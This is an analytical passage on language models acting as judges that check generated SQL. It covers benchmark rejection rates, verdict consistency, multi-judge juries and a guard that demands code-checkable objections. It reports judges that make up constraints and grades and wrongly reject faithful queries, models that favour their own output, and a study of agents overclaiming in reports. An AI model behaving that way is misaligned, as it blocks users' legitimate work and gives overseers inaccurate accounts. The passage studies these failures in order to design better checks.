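How well can a model judge a query if it simply reads the question, the database schema and the SQL? Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *NL2SQL-BUGs*, built a benchmark for this from 1,019 correct queries and 999 with semantic errors, all produced by text-to-SQL systems on BIRD's questions. Experts sorted the errors into 31 types. The average accuracy of six models was 75.2%, where guessing would give about 50%, but they made different kinds of mistake:

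| Model | Wrong queries rejected | Right queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 39% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same accuracy, 76.8%, but would behave very differently in a guard. If 900 of 1,000 queries were right, GPT-4o would reject about 85 of the 100 wrong ones and 284 of the right ones, so fewer than a quarter of its rejections would be justified. Gemini would reject about 67 of the wrong ones and 125 of the right ones.

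Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 86% of the wrong queries in this test. In the SQLens test, it rejected only 10% of the wrong queries it had written itself from the plain prompt. The two tests used different prompts and queries, so the comparison is rough. Still, Gong and colleagues also warn that models favour their own output, so a developer who wants a model to check queries should probably try one that didn't write them.

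The models identified missing filters more often than most other errors. When a query omitted a condition that the question stated, five of the six models named that fault in 58–71% of cases, and Gemini did so in 36%. They rarely noticed when a query omitted a condition that the question only implied. They named errors involving `DISTINCT`, such as counting doses instead of patients, at most 7% of the time. These figures understate how many errors the models caught, because a model can reject a query without naming the right fault. *DataTrace* (2026) concludes that the models can detect that something is wrong but not identify why. This makes repair difficult because a retry needs a specific message.

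The models did help check the benchmarks themselves. GPT-4o flagged errors in the reference queries of BIRD and Spider, and people confirmed 106 in BIRD (6.9% of its development questions) and 16 in Spider.

All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later work with the benchmark gives little idea of how current models would perform. Hong and colleagues compared their own detector with models of the same generation as those six. *Why, Where, How* (2026) studies repair and normally tells the model which type of error to fix, so its results don't measure detection.

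Evidence from a working system suggests that newer models make better judges. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examined 234 verdicts. In 148 of them, the judge had wrongly called a faithful query unfaithful. The sample was chosen for calibration, so this 63% isn't the judge's normal error rate. By the audit's approximate classification, about two-thirds of these false alarms involved an invented grade, and more than half involved a constraint the judge had made up. Two upgraded judges corrected over 94% of the cases with invented grades.

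### Fixed checks first, then a judge

*A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses both kinds of check. GPT-5.2 writes the query, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, looks for faults such as joins on the wrong columns. The query then goes through nine stages of ordinary code before a tenth stage runs it. Most of the nine reject certain queries, such as those that select every column or contain more than one statement. Another rewrites functions that belong to a different database's version of SQL.

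A *judge*, again GPT-4.1-mini, then reads the question, the SQL and the first few rows of the result. It is told to reject only clear contradictions. For example, if the user asked how many tickets there are and the result is a list of hundreds of tickets, the judge rejects it, and its explanation goes back to GPT-5.2 for another attempt. Running the cheap, fixed checks first saves money because many bad queries never reach the database or the judge. Without the fixed checks, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points, and the average number of database runs per question rose from 1.2 to 2.8.

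A lenient judge may well miss the absent date filter, since it could accept any number as a plausible answer to a question about a number. The researchers use a stricter procedure to score finished answers, in which the judge must list the conditions, groupings and output columns needed to answer the question and match each to a specific part of the SQL before giving a score. This is the same comparison as in the phrase table for the prednisolone query, but a model can apply it to wording that nobody has written a rule for.

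The system scored 91.7% on 900 questions about a company's data, compared with 37.1% for the next best, but both the scoring and the comparison favour it. An answer counted as correct only if it passed the system's own fixed checks and GPT-5.2, which had also written the SQL, then judged it correct without a reference answer. On 120 public questions with known answers, the system got 85.8% right. Its rivals had scored 63–73% on the larger set that includes these questions, so the true gap is probably much smaller. The published ablations don't test removing the judge, so its contribution is unknown.

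### Why a verdict can change

A fixed rule always returns the same verdict for the same input, so a developer can test it once on a thousand old queries and know how it will treat them in future. A model samples its answer, so two calls with identical input can disagree. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, across 29 tasks, a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% probability of matching the verdict of 50 trials. Verdicts also depend on the wording of the prompt, the order of the options and the choice of model, so an update by the provider can change them even if the guard stays the same.

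Newer judges can be much more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports by AI agents eight times each. All eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the reports, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. The task was not SQL, but the result suggests that random variation is becoming a smaller problem. A consistent judge can still be wrong every time, as can a rule that treats every "history of" as past.

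Requiring several judges to agree lets fewer wrong queries through but also rejects more right ones. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies juries of models that accept a query only if every member does. If three judges were each as accurate as GPT-4o was on NL2SQL-BUGs and their errors were independent, together they would accept only 0.3% of wrong queries, but also only 32% of right ones. Real judges tend to make some of the same mistakes, so a real jury would accept more of both.

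A guard can get more out of a judge by asking for an objection that code can check. Instead of "incorrect", the judge could return this for the query without a date:

```json
{
  "phrase": "since March",
  "missing_condition_on": "given_on"
}
```

Fixed code then checks that the user's question contains those words and that the query has no condition on that column. If the judge has made up a constraint, the first check fails and the guard discards the objection. If both checks pass, the guard has a specific message for the retry and a reason to show the user.
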